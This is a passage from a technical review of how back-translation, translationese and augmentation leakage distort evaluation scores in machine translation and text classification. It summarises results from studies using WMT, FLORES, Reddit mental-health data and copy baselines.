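Machine translation shows a pattern similar to the one on XNLI. Adding back-translated data to a system's training set often sharply raises its automatic score on test sentences that are themselves translations, but raises it little or even lowers it on sentences that people wrote in the source language. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that professional translators preferred the output of such systems on both kinds of sentence, which suggests that the gains don't come only from the added data resembling the test set. The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used systems trained from scratch, so their exact scores don't represent current systems.

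### Real targets and synthetic sources

A system that translates Estonian into English learns from paired sentences, and few such pairs exist. English text on its own is plentiful, and back-translation turns it into training pairs. A team first trains an English-to-Estonian system on the genuine pairs and uses it to translate English news into Estonian. The team then trains the Estonian-to-English system on both the genuine and the synthetic pairs. The machine's mistakes end up in the Estonian source, so the system still learns its English output from sentences that people wrote.

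WMT, the yearly competition that long supplied the standard test sets, used the same sentence pairs for both translation directions until 2019. In its Estonian-English test sets, some of the Estonian sentences were therefore original and others were human translations from English. Researchers call these the "original" and "reverse" halves, although they are not always equal in size.

| Pair | Estonian source | English target |
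|---|---|---|
| Original half of the test set | Written in Estonian | Human translation |
| Reverse half of the test set | Human translation | Written in English |
| Back-translated training pair | Machine translation | Written in English |

Like a back-translated training pair, a reverse test pair has translationese on the source side and natural text on the target side. Most users, however, want to translate text originally written in the source language, as in the original half of the test set.

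The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of the short word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short.

### Where BLEU and human judges disagree

Edunov and colleagues at Facebook compared systems trained only on genuine sentence pairs with systems that also had back-translated data. They tested translation between English and German and between English and Russian, using 500 sentences originally written in each language of each pair. Professional translators rated the outputs without knowing which system had produced them. The table shows the change after adding back-translated data, with ratings in standard deviations.

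| Direction | BLEU, original half | BLEU, reverse half | Human rating, original half | Human rating, reverse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +7.6 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +5.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +10.1 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.25 | +0.09 |

Back-translation clearly improved BLEU only on the reverse half. The human judges' ratings improved on both halves, and improved more on the original half in all four translation directions. If the systems had merely adapted to translated input, the ratings should have improved mainly on the reverse half.

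To test the effect of translated input directly, the team had translators translate the references of the original half back into the source language, which gave every source sentence a translationese version with the same reference. Both kinds of system scored much higher on these versions. In English to German, the score rose from 33.7 to 39.7 for the system without back-translated data and from 32.3 to 39.2 for the system with it. Across the four directions, the systems with back-translated data gained only 0.3 to 0.9 points more than the others, far too little to explain the differences of 5.7 to 10.1 points on the reverse half.

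Changing the references had a much larger effect. For the reverse half, translators produced new references by translating the source sentences, so the references became translationese as well. The systems' inputs and outputs stayed the same. Against the new references, the BLEU gains fell from 7.6, 5.7, 10.1 and 8.5 points to 2.3, −2.4, 0.9 and −5.7. Most of the gain therefore depended on having natural text as the reference.

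Edunov and colleagues attribute this to fluency. A system trained on hundreds of millions of real German sentences writes more natural German, which raises BLEU when the reference is natural German but not when the reference is a translation. Native speakers who saw only the outputs found the back-translation system more fluent in 50 of 100 English-to-German comparisons and less fluent in 33. At WMT in 2018, a Facebook system that relied heavily on back-translation ranked first with human judges and sixth by BLEU.

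A BLEU gain on only one half of a test set is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because the wording of the references can affect the score. This objection does not apply to XNLI, where the model predicts a label and its output is not compared with a reference text.

### Forward translation, topic and style

*Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) added forward translation to the comparison. In this method, a machine translates natural source text into the target language, so only the target is synthetic. The table gives the paper's French-to-English results, with BLEU averaged over six yearly test sets and fluency rated from 1 to 5 by four native speakers.

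| Training data | BLEU, original half | BLEU, reverse half | Fluency, original half | Fluency, reverse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs only | 37.3 | 35.2 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| With back-translation | 36.0 | 39.5 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| With forward translation | 38.0 | 33.6 | 3.60 | 3.70 |

Forward translation had the best BLEU score on the half of the test set with original source sentences, but the worst fluency on both halves. Restricting a test to original source sentences, as WMT began to do in 2019, therefore does not make BLEU reliable for comparing kinds of augmentation. A system that has learned to write translationese can still score well against the translated references.

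The judges' preference for back-translation was narrower here than in the Facebook study. The three systems did not differ significantly in how much of the meaning they kept on the original half. The judges also often disagreed about fluency, with an agreement score of 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

Bogoychev and Sennrich point out that the two halves differ in topic as well as style. French newspapers cover subjects like local elections in Quebec, while the English articles in the test sets mostly cover American or international news. Back-translation starts from English news, so it also adapts a system to the topics of the reverse half.

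To separate topic from style, one experiment used English news that people had translated into French and a machine had translated back into English, giving text with English topics in a translated style. The experiment compared how well two language models predicted this text, one trained on natural English news and the other on English that a machine had translated from French news. The first model should have done better if only topic mattered, and the second if only style mattered. Their perplexities were almost equal, at 98.0 and 99.7 (lower is better), which suggests that both topic and style contribute. XNLI offers a cleaner comparison because back-translating its training set left the topics unchanged.

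### Marking synthetic sentences with a tag

Researchers had found that back-translation worked better when they dropped and shuffled words in the synthetic source sentences. The usual explanation was that this noise made the data more diverse. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, proposed that the noise simply shows the system which sources are synthetic. They left the sentences intact and put a reserved token, or tag, in front of each synthetic one.

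In English to German, average BLEU was 32.1 without back-translated data, 33.1 with it, 34.7 when the back-translated sources were damaged and 34.8 when they were tagged. Combining damage and tags brought no further gain (34.5), as one would expect if both have the same effect. In English to French, ordinary back-translation lowered the average from 32.8 to 29.2, but tagged back-translation raised it to 34.1.

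Caswell and colleagues then added the tag to natural test sentences, so that the system would treat them as synthetic. BLEU fell by 2.9 points. The share of output words copied from the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% overlap in the back-translated data. The system had learned to translate tagged sentences differently, reproducing flaws in the synthetic data such as copied source words.

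In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) compared tagged and untagged back-translation on the two halves of WMT test sets, the original half, whose source text is natural, and the reverse half, whose source text is translated. Untagged back-translation lowered BLEU on every original half they tested, between English and German and between English and French. The largest drop was on the 2014 English-to-French test set, where BLEU fell from 38.2 to 26.1 on the original half but rose from 33.5 to 39.6 on the reverse half. With tags, the scores were 39.7 and 36.5, so tagging removed the loss on natural text but also part of the gain on translated text.

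In the training data, the tag marked only machine translations. Adding it at test time lowered BLEU on natural sentences by 2.0 to 11.1 points, but raised BLEU on human-translated sentences in six of eight tests, by up to 3.6 points. The systems therefore seem to handle human and machine translations similarly. This is the best evidence in translation research that augmentation can adapt a system to translationese at the expense of natural text.

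Marie and colleagues used no human judges, but BLEU's insensitivity to fluency can hardly explain the 12-point loss, because the tagged system trained on the same natural French sentences and did not have this loss.

The original half may have suffered much less in the other two studies partly because they generated back-translations differently. Marie and colleagues searched for a highly probable translation, which produces very regular text. Bogoychev and Sennrich sampled words at random according to their probabilities, as did Edunov and colleagues for English to German. Sampling leaves noise in the text, and if that noise works like a tag, those systems could already identify synthetic sources.

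Bogoychev and Sennrich found that a system can distinguish original from translated text without a tag on the source. They trained one on back-translated and forward-translated pairs and had it predict whether each French sentence was original or translated. It labelled 89% of the original French test sentences as original, compared with 51% of the human translations. Because people produced these translations, machine errors cannot explain the difference, but topic could.

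Large translation systems later adopted tags. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's translation system for 200 languages, reports using a different tag for each of three sources of additional data and suggests that this can work better than one tag for all three.

### When genuine pairs are scarce

Back-translation helps more when a system has few genuine sentence pairs. Marie and colleagues simulated this setting by keeping only 200,000 pairs and adding a million back-translations. BLEU rose on both halves of every test set, by 0.7 to 12.4 points on original text and by 2.1 to 21.1 on translated text. Tagging the back-translations made little difference. The team suggests this is because back-translations from such a weak system are too poor to resemble human translationese.

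These experiments still used German and French, with most of the data removed. Bogoychev and Sennrich tested Estonian-to-English translation with 900,000 genuine sentence pairs and back-translations from two systems. Back-translations from the better system raised BLEU by 2.1 points on the original half of the 2018 test set and by 7.4 on the reverse half, where the Estonian had been translated from English. Those from the weaker system lowered BLEU by 1.5 points on the original half but raised it by 2.2 on the reverse half, so testing only on the reverse half would have missed the loss.

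### How FLORES was translated

Most low-resource languages have no WMT test set, so researchers rely on FLORES, a family of test sets that began with Nepali and Sinhala. For *The FLORES Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Chen and colleagues (2019) took sentences from the English, Nepali and Sinhala Wikipedias and translated about as many into English as out of it.

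A Nepali-to-English system trained without back-translated data scored 4.9 BLEU on sentences originally written in Nepali and 9.1 on sentences translated into Nepali from English. The two halves of a test set can therefore differ in score before any augmentation. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the system's training data was closer to English Wikipedia than to Nepali Wikipedia. Back-translation raised the overall Nepali-to-English score from 7.6 to 15.1, but they do not report the gain separately for each half.

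The next version of the test set no longer mixed source languages. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, took all 3,001 sentences from English Wikimedia sites and had professionals translate them into 101 languages. FLORES-200 and FLORES+ later extended the collection to more than 200 languages. A Nepali-to-English test therefore consists entirely of reverse pairs, where back-translation tends to raise BLEU most, while an English-to-Nepali test has only original pairs, where BLEU can miss gains in fluency. In a test between Spanish and Aymara, both sides are translations from English.

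Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the problem but conjecture that its effects are "rather marginal" for low-resource languages, because systems still make so many severe mistakes. They give no measurement to support this, and systems have improved much since 2021. They were stricter about machine translation and rejected professional translations that looked like copies of a commercial system's output, since such copies would have favoured that system.

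### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, tested FLORES+ against more natural text in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. They started from a small version of the No Language Left Behind system and trained it further on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and filtered web data. For translation into English, BLEU changed as follows:

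| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Dialogues | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| FLORES+ | 12.8 | 6.9 |

A team that relied on FLORES+ would have concluded that the new data had ruined the system. The gain on stories is unsurprising, since the training data came from the same collection, but the dialogues came from a separate textbook. The result doesn't isolate the effect of translationese, because FLORES+ also differs in topic and has poor Jinghpaw translations, of which a native speaker judged only one of 50 to be correct.

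High FLORES scores can also come from memorisation. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Bloomz, a language model whose training data included FLORES. On FLORES, Bloomz often scored above 60 BLEU when translating into Tamil, even from reworded sources, but it scored close to zero on other English-to-Tamil test sets.

On tasks other than translation, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested English-only models on English questions that had been translated into Spanish and back. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.7 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but scores rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points on another question set. Translated wording can therefore raise or lower scores, though translation errors may account for some of the losses.

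None of these studies compares systems with and without back-translation on the two halves of a test set in a low-resource language. That comparison would still be useful, because *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation for a system that covers more than 1,600 languages.

The same project uses a newer test set, *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and Coria Meglioli, 2025), which now covers 275 languages. Its sentences were originally written in several widely spoken languages other than English. This reduces the dependence on English, but the test sentences for a language such as Jinghpaw would still be translations.

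## Variants of the same example in both training and test data

If a team augments its data before splitting it into training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising reworded copies of its training examples. The closest measurement of this effect on text comes from Reddit posts altered by synonym replacement and random deletion. It uses F1, which combines the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's members it finds. F1 on the smallest class was close to 1 when copies of the same post appeared in both training and test data, and between 0.62 and 0.77 when they did not. Studies of repeated posts, purchase records and inflected words show that the inflation can range from almost nothing to tens of points.

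For example, a model trained on the invented complaint "The hotel in Porto lost our booking twice" can label the variants "The hotel in Porto lost our reservation twice" and "The hotel in Porto lost booking twice" from the words "Porto" and "twice" alone. Remembering those words does not help it label a new complaint such as "Nobody at the desk could find our name".

Having variants of the same example in both training and test data makes the test score wrong without necessarily making the model worse. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) adds that augmented test data can hide a model's overfitting to the characteristics of augmented data.

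Some teams split the data before augmenting it. *Data Augmentation for Emotion Detection in Small Imbalanced Text Data* (2023) describes generating five paraphrases of each training text after the split. *Enhancing Depressive Post Detection in Bangla* (2024) duplicated posts from the rarer class only in the training set, citing leakage as the reason. No audit seems to have counted how many papers augment before splitting.

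### Altered copies of software tests

More and Bradbury (2025), in *Assessing Data Augmentation-Induced Bias in Training and Testing of Machine Learning Models*, compared a model's results on new examples with its results on altered versions of its training examples. Their data was program code, not natural language, but the alterations resemble word replacement. The model classified "flaky" software tests by the cause of their flakiness. Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code has not changed.

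The dataset, FlakyCat, has two altered versions of each original test. The alterations replace variable names, constants and test names with random words and add variables that the code never uses. They were meant to leave the cause of the flakiness, and so the label, intact.

In the second of two experiments, More and Bradbury trained a classifier based on CodeBERT, a 2020 model for code, on 295 original tests only. They then evaluated it on 74 unseen originals and 717 altered versions of the training tests.

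| Cause of flakiness | Number of unseen tests | F1, unseen tests | F1, altered training tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for another process | 26 | 61% | 69% | +8 |
| Unordered collections | 7 | 75% | 88% | +13 |
| Concurrency | 9 | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Time | 8 | 57% | 69% | +12 |
| Test order dependency | 24 | 86% | 81% | −5 |
| Mean | | 64% | 72% | +8 |

More and Bradbury take the gap as a sign that augmentation introduces artefacts that make altered tests easier to classify. But the model had not trained on any altered tests, so it could not have learned to use such artefacts. A simpler explanation is that the model recognised familiar code under new names. Running the model on altered versions of the 74 unseen tests would have helped to separate the two explanations. If it had also done better on those than on their originals, the alterations themselves would have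 been making the tests easier.

The category figures are based on very few unseen tests. There are only seven for unordered collections, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes the share found by 14 percentage points. The reversal for test order dependency may be due to chance, although More and Bradbury suggest that this category has distinctive patterns that carry over to new tests.

A score of 72% is fairly low for tests so close to the training data. Either the new names kept the model from recognizing many familiar tests, or it had not learned its training tests well. Its score on the unaltered training tests would help to show which, but More and Bradbury do not report it.

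Their first experiment kept each original and its altered versions on the same side of the split, which rules out leakage between variants. Mean F1 was 48% when the model was trained and tested on originals alone, and 60% when both sets also included the altered versions. However, the first test set contained 74 originals, and the second added 144 altered versions. The 12-point gain therefore combines the effect of extra training data with the effect of a different test. Scoring both models on the 74 originals would have shown how much the training data helped.

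In both experiments, a model trained on about 300 originals was tested on 74 unseen originals, yet mean F1 was 48% in the first and 64% in the second. This difference is unexplained, but the experiments used different splits, and More and Bradbury report no repeated runs. If a new split can move the score by 16 points, the gaps of 8 and 12 points could also be largely due to chance.

### Synonym replacement on Reddit posts

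*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) examined leakage in English text. The dataset had 149,195 original Reddit posts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal thoughts, and 113,081 copies altered by synonym replacement and random deletion, two of the four EDA operations. Only 500 originals were about schizophrenia, and altered copies brought that class up to 35,000 posts.

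When the team split all the posts at random, 50.2% of the test posts shared a source example with a training post. The share was 100% for schizophrenia, 99.5% for anxiety and 94.7% for depression. It was zero for suicidal thoughts, the only class that wasn't augmented.

A standard search for near-duplicates missed many of these links. The search compared overlapping five-word sequences and flagged 29.1% of the test posts. Of the remaining posts, 30.0% shared a source with the training set. Replacing one word can change five of these sequences, so a few synonyms can hide a copy from the search even when most of the post is unchanged.

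Boulila and colleagues then made a grouped split, with only original posts in the test set. The dataset did not record which original each copy came from, so they matched them by similarity. Across 12 models, F1 on schizophrenia ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, with an uncertainty of about 0.08 either way because the test set had only 75 schizophrenia posts. They describe the figure for the random split as "close to 1" but give no table of those results.

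The large drop suggests that the random split was badly misleading. Two cues could have contributed to the high score. Models could have recognised variants of training posts, and they could also have used the alterations themselves to predict the class. Nearly 99% of the schizophrenia posts were altered copies, while none of the posts about suicidal thoughts were, so odd synonyms and missing words were more common in some classes than others. The clean test set removed both cues at once because it contained neither altered copies nor variants of training posts.

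Augmentation still helped on the clean test. A simple word-frequency classifier averaged an F1 of 0.489 across the four classes when trained on originals alone and 0.748 when trained on originals and altered copies. The team did not try training on unaltered copies, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the rewording.

No published experiment appears to measure the same leak for back-translation. Back-translation can change sentence structure as well as vocabulary, which may make variants harder for a model to recognise, but also harder for a duplicate search to find.

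### Exact copies and repeated posts

A leak inflates the score more for some models than for others. In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, Hammad and Rababah (2026) cut long Reddit posts into pieces and duplicated pieces from the rarer classes. In one version, they did this before the train-test split. In the other, they did it after the split and duplicated only training pieces. The table shows average F1 across six classes.

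| Model | Cut and copied before the split | Split first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

XGBoost combines many decision trees and can fit small details of its training data, which probably explains why it gained most from the leak. Its lead over logistic regression was 27 points with the leak and about one point without it. The support vector machine fell from second place to last. A team that chose its model by the leaky scores would have favoured the one best at recognising repeated text. The leaked texts were exact copies and pieces of the same post, and reworded variants may produce a smaller effect.

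*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports smaller effects for models that sort purchases into categories by their descriptions. Having identical descriptions in both training and test data raised the accuracy of models that learn from words by 0.8 to 8.6 points. On one dataset, DistilBERT classified 54.0% of purchases correctly when their descriptions had appeared in training and 29.6% when they had not, but its overall accuracy fell only from 43.8% to 40.4% under a grouped split.

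One likely reason is that descriptions missing from the training set in a random split tend to be rare, and rare descriptions are harder to classify anyway. The gap between familiar and new examples can therefore be much larger than the error in the overall score. The 8-point gap in the flaky-test experiment likewise does not show how much a mixed test set would have inflated the result.

Many datasets contain repeated texts before augmentation. In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found exact duplicates in 18 of 20 widely used social media datasets. They trained models on 19 of the datasets, first with all the training posts and then without those that duplicated a test post. The test sets stayed the same.

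The largest effect was on Twitter 16, a set of 818 posts about rumours. Removing exact duplicates lowered F1 from 62.6 to 51.9, and removing near-duplicates as well lowered it to 43.0. Part of this drop may come from having fewer posts to train on. Effects on the other datasets were mostly small. Removing exact duplicates lowered F1 on 13 of the 19 datasets, but by no more than a point on nine of those. It raised F1 on four, including a hate-speech dataset where F1 rose from 78.2 to 80.4.

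Mu and colleagues found that, in five misinformation datasets, models correctly labelled about 99% of the test posts that had an exact duplicate in the training set. Duplicates often had little effect on the overall score because most test posts had none. Augmenting the data before splitting it is more serious because it can put a close variant of almost every test post in the training set.

Mu and colleagues also report that removing duplicates changed the ranking of models on 17 of the 19 datasets. However, chance could easily reorder these rankings, because the five "models" in each were snapshots from the end of a single training run, and their scores often differed by less than a point.

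### Shared word stems in low-resource languages

A test example can also share only part of its text with the training data. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) studied a dataset for rating how similar two sentences are in a given respect, such as the number of people. Only 0.042% of the test examples appeared in full in the training set, but 27% of the individual test sentences did. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how this overlap affected scores.

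Researchers have measured the effect of partial overlap in morphological inflection, a task studied in many low-resource languages. The model receives a word's dictionary form, or lemma, and a grammatical category, such as "see" and "present participle", and must produce the inflected form, "seeing". The forms of one word usually share a stem, much as augmented variants share a source example, although augmentation did not cause the overlap in these datasets.

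*SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020) describes a benchmark that includes Lingala, Māori and Zulu, each with fewer than 400 training examples. Its creators removed exact repeats and then split the inflected forms at random, so "seeing" could be in the training set and "saw" in the test set. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, instead kept all forms of a lemma in the same set. With this split, accuracy fell by as much as 95 points in low-resource languages and by about 10 points on average in high-resource ones.

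In *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?*, Liu and Hulden (2021) looked at six African languages from the 2020 benchmark, including Akan, Lingala and Swahili. Every lemma in the test sets also occurred in the training data. When they separated the lemmas so that none appeared in both training and test data, a transformer almost completely failed, although the inflections in these datasets are very regular.

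The model seems to have failed mainly because it could not copy stems it had never seen. Accuracy rose sharply when Liu and Hulden added the test lemmas, but none of their inflected forms, to the training data as copying exercises. Augmentation without the test lemmas also helped. Adding 2,000 training examples with invented stems, built from short letter sequences in the language, significantly improved accuracy in every language they tested. In this case, augmentation made the model less dependent on familiar stems.

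Training and test data can share grammatical categories as well as lemmas. If the training set contains "seeing" and "sat", the test item "saw" has a familiar lemma and a familiar category, the past tense, while "ate" has only a familiar category. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, note that systems in a 2022 competition did much worse on unfamiliar categories, while unfamiliar lemmas made much less difference. In their own tests on six languages, including Swahili, average accuracy with small, randomly sampled training sets was 70% for familiar categories and 34% for unfamiliar ones. They recommend reporting each kind of overlap separately instead of removing all shared lemmas from the test.

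The number of different stems in the training data may explain part of the disagreement about lemmas. In the original Finnish data that Liu and Hulden used, only 3% of the test lemmas also occurred in training. The model still did far better with that data than when trained on seven times as many forms from just 100 lemmas, none of them in the test set. Removing a 3% overlap can hardly explain such a drop. More likely, 100 stems were too few for the model to learn to copy new ones.

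Small datasets also make a clean test harder to run. The Southern Sotho data had only 26 lemmas, so setting aside a fifth of them left about five for testing. Liu and Hulden therefore repeated the experiment on the African languages with five different splits and averaged the results.

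## Augmentation compared with copying the training data

Adding altered copies to a training set also makes training longer, which can raise a score by itself. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (Piedboeuf and Langlais, 2024) reports tests of BERT trained on 10 or 20 English texts, with and without augmentation. Copying the texts unchanged worked about as well as EDA or back-translation, and on average none of these did much better than careful training on the original texts alone. A higher score after augmentation may therefore come from longer training, rather than from the model learning the task better or learning a shortcut. However, in a 2026 experiment on a small language model trained from scratch, altered text worked clearly better than repeated text.

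### How extra examples lengthen training

At each training step, the training program shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and teams often fix the number of epochs in advance. With 100 examples and batches of 10, ten epochs take 100 steps. If a team adds four variants of each example, the same ten epochs take 500 steps.

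If 100 training steps were too few, the augmented model, which takes 500, will score higher even if the variants taught it nothing new. A copy baseline controls for this by including each example five times, unchanged, so that its model also takes 500 steps. If the augmented model still scores higher, by more than chance would produce, the new wording must have helped.

Models fine-tuned on small datasets are commonly trained for too few steps. Three epochs used to be standard advice for BERT, but in the experiments of *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), three epochs on 1,000 examples came to only 96 steps, and longer training gave better and more stable results. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports that many more runs failed when BERT trained for three epochs on 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. It attributes the failures to the smaller number of steps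 rather than examples.

### Five tasks and a better-trained baseline

Piedboeuf and Langlais used five English datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Two datasets contain tweets, one labelled by whether each tweet is ironic and the other also by the kind of irony. TREC6 contains questions labelled with one of six types, such as questions about people or places, and SNIPS contains short commands labelled with one of seven intents, such as playing music. The average text length ranges from 9 to 19 words across the datasets.

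For each dataset, the team drew a starting set of 10 or 20 examples with equal numbers from each class, rounding up where necessary. They repeated every condition 15 times. They measured accuracy on the two binary tasks and F1 averaged over the classes on the other three.

They took unusual care over the model without augmentation. They trained it until its score on a separate validation set had not improved for 50 epochs, then kept the best version. One earlier study waited only 5 to 20 epochs for an improvement, and another trained for eight epochs after a warm-up period. They also searched for a good learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and tried softening the labels to make the model less certain of them.

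The new procedure raised several published baselines without augmentation. Scores rose from 48.6 to 66.8 on SNIPS, from 79.4 to 91.6 on TREC6 and from 52.9 to 60.6 on SST-2. Compared with the team's earlier study, the gains ranged from zero to 3.5 points. Piedboeuf and Langlais report that the improvements were larger than those the earlier studies had obtained from augmentation. They did not test each change to the procedure separately, so part of the improvement may come from the learning rate or the softened labels instead of the longer training.

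### Copies, rewrites and new examples

The table gives the average score over the five datasets. "Real additional data" means unused examples from the original training sets. Adding them shows how much a team could gain by collecting and labelling more texts.

| Added to the training set | 10 starting examples | 20 starting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Unchanged copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
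| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translation through German | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, given three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Real additional data | 66.1 | 70.7 |

EDA and copying differed by no more than 0.2 points. The team also compared each pair of methods ten times, once for each dataset at each size. EDA was significantly better than copying in two of the ten comparisons and never significantly worse. Back-translation was never significantly better than copying and was worse in two. EDA may therefore have a small benefit, but most of the comparisons show none.

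The effects on some individual datasets were larger than the averages. With 20 starting examples, EDA raised the score on TREC6 from 43.3 to 48.0, but copying the examples unchanged raised it to 49.3. On SNIPS, EDA raised the score from 80.4 to 83.2 and copying raised it to 83.4. On the simpler irony task, both methods lowered accuracy, from 61.9% to 58.9% with EDA and 57.1% with copying.

Copying could still help the well-trained baseline because training stopped after 50 epochs without improvement, rather than after a set number of steps without improvement. Copies add steps to each epoch, so the copy runs had more steps in which to improve before training stopped. How many more is uncertain, because the paper's text gives ten added examples per original, while the caption to these results gives one.

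The new examples from GPT-3.5 had a much larger effect. With 10 starting examples, they raised accuracy on SST-2 from 62.4% to 87.7%. Adding real data raised it only to 82.3%, and BERT needed 500 real examples to reach 87.7%. Paraphrases by the same model made little difference on average, so the benefit seems to come from new content, which GPT-3.5 can supply because it was trained on a great deal of other text. The new examples can also contain their own word cues.

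On the simpler irony task, new examples from GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 49.2%, about the level of guessing. The team observed that the model had trouble with irony and the style of tweets. With 10 starting examples, even adding real data lowered the score on the harder irony task, from 25.8 to 19.3. These two datasets are therefore poor tests of any method at this size, and most of the useful evidence comes from the other three.

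### Training without validation data

The careful procedure depends on validation sets of 460 to 872 labelled examples, which a team with only 20 labelled examples would not have. Piedboeuf and Langlais therefore repeated the experiment without validation data, training each model for a random number of epochs between 50 and 150.

The average score was 47.9 without augmentation, 49.6 with copies of the training data, 49.1 with EDA and 44.8 with back-translation. A method that masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps with words that suit the label did slightly better than copying, at 50.6. New examples from GPT-3.5 raised the average to 57.2, and additional real data raised it to 68.8.

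In another version, the team moved all the validation examples into the training set and trained for only four to eight epochs. The baseline then scored 75.8, compared with 77.8 for EDA and 78.6 for copies. New examples from GPT-3.5 lowered the score to 71.6. Only real additional data did better than copying, with a score of 82.4.

EDA raised the score in both versions compared with no augmentation, but copying the training data was simpler and worked slightly better. Without validation data, practitioners can't see that a model needs more training, so they are more likely to mistake the effect of accidentally training longer for a benefit of rewriting.

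### What equal scores leave open

Piedboeuf and Langlais tested augmentation on short English texts with balanced classes, using one model from 2018. With 500 or 1,000 starting examples, the average scores for EDA, back-translation and copying were all within a point of the baseline average. These methods need separate tests in languages with poor machine translation and synonym dictionaries.

The experiment did not test for shortcuts. Two models with the same average score can rely on different features, as in the XNLI experiments, where back-translation made RoBERTa less dependent on word overlap but worse at recognising opposites. An EDA model and a copy model that both score about 57.7 could also rely on different features.

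One possible shortcut is the accidental link between "Okafor" and the positive label. Unchanged copies would repeat this link as often as synonym replacement does, and so would training for more epochs. The repetition is therefore not specific to augmentation. To isolate the effect of the rewording, an experiment would have to compare a model trained on augmented data with one trained on copies, and measure each model's response to the name as well as its accuracy.

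### Copies of rare classes

Two more recent studies include copies or something close to them. Both use imbalanced data, which Piedboeuf and Langlais left out. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* adds examples of the five rarest emotions in GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit comments. The table shows average F1 on those five emotions for DistilBERT and LaBSE, a multilingual model.

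| Added examples of the rare emotions | DistilBERT | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.211 |
| Three copies of each | 0.229 | 0.330 |
| Five copies of each | 0.307 | 0.327 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, given five real ones | 0.309 | 0.326 |
| Back-translation by the translation service DeepL | 0.387 | 0.377 |

Training on five copies of the training data produced 62% of the improvement that DistilBERT gained from back-translation, and 70% of LaBSE's. New examples from GPT-3.5 were no better than five copies. Back-translation scored 0.05 to 0.08 higher than copying, which suggests that new wording can help when a class is rare.

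This lead is inconclusive. The back-translations went through ten languages, so each comment could have up to ten variants, compared with five copies. More copies might have closed the gap for DistilBERT, though LaBSE gained nothing from going from three to five copies. The rarest emotion, grief, has only 75 examples in the dataset, so chance could also have affected these scores.

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* includes a method that looks for a point between two examples of the same class and adds the nearest training text. Since that text is already in the training set, the method in effect repeats selected examples. It was statistically tied with EDA on six of the seven English datasets in this comparison, and with back-translation also on six.

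The differences were largest on a version of GoEmotions with 28 classes. F1 was 0.182 without augmentation, 0.277 with either EDA or back-translation, and 0.292 with the repeated texts. Six methods based on language models scored between 0.203 and 0.257. The paper attributes the success of the repeated texts to how well they preserve the structure of each class.

Longer training could account for much of the gain over no augmentation. Every run lasted three epochs, and augmentation doubled the number of examples, so the baseline took only about half as many steps. Training time cannot explain why augmentation with language models did worse than repetition, because both took about the same number of steps. The language models' examples may have been too different from the real comments, or sometimes wrongly labelled.

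### Costs and benefits of language-model paraphrases

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) asked when paraphrases by a language model are worth their cost. They used six English datasets covering news, sentiment and user requests, with 5 to 100 original texts per class and up to 15 variants of each text. They trained 267,300 classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

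The team mainly compared paraphrases from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 with a cheaper method in which BERT inserts words that fit the context. Most comparisons showed no significant difference. Where paraphrasing did better, its advantage was greatest with 5 to 20 texts per class. In that range, accuracy was 2% to 11% higher in relative terms when the team trained all of a classifier's weights. With 30 or more texts, the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 4%. Producing 15 variants for each of 100 texts per class cost about $5 with a language model and $0.30 with BERT. The team recommends language models only for the smallest datasets.

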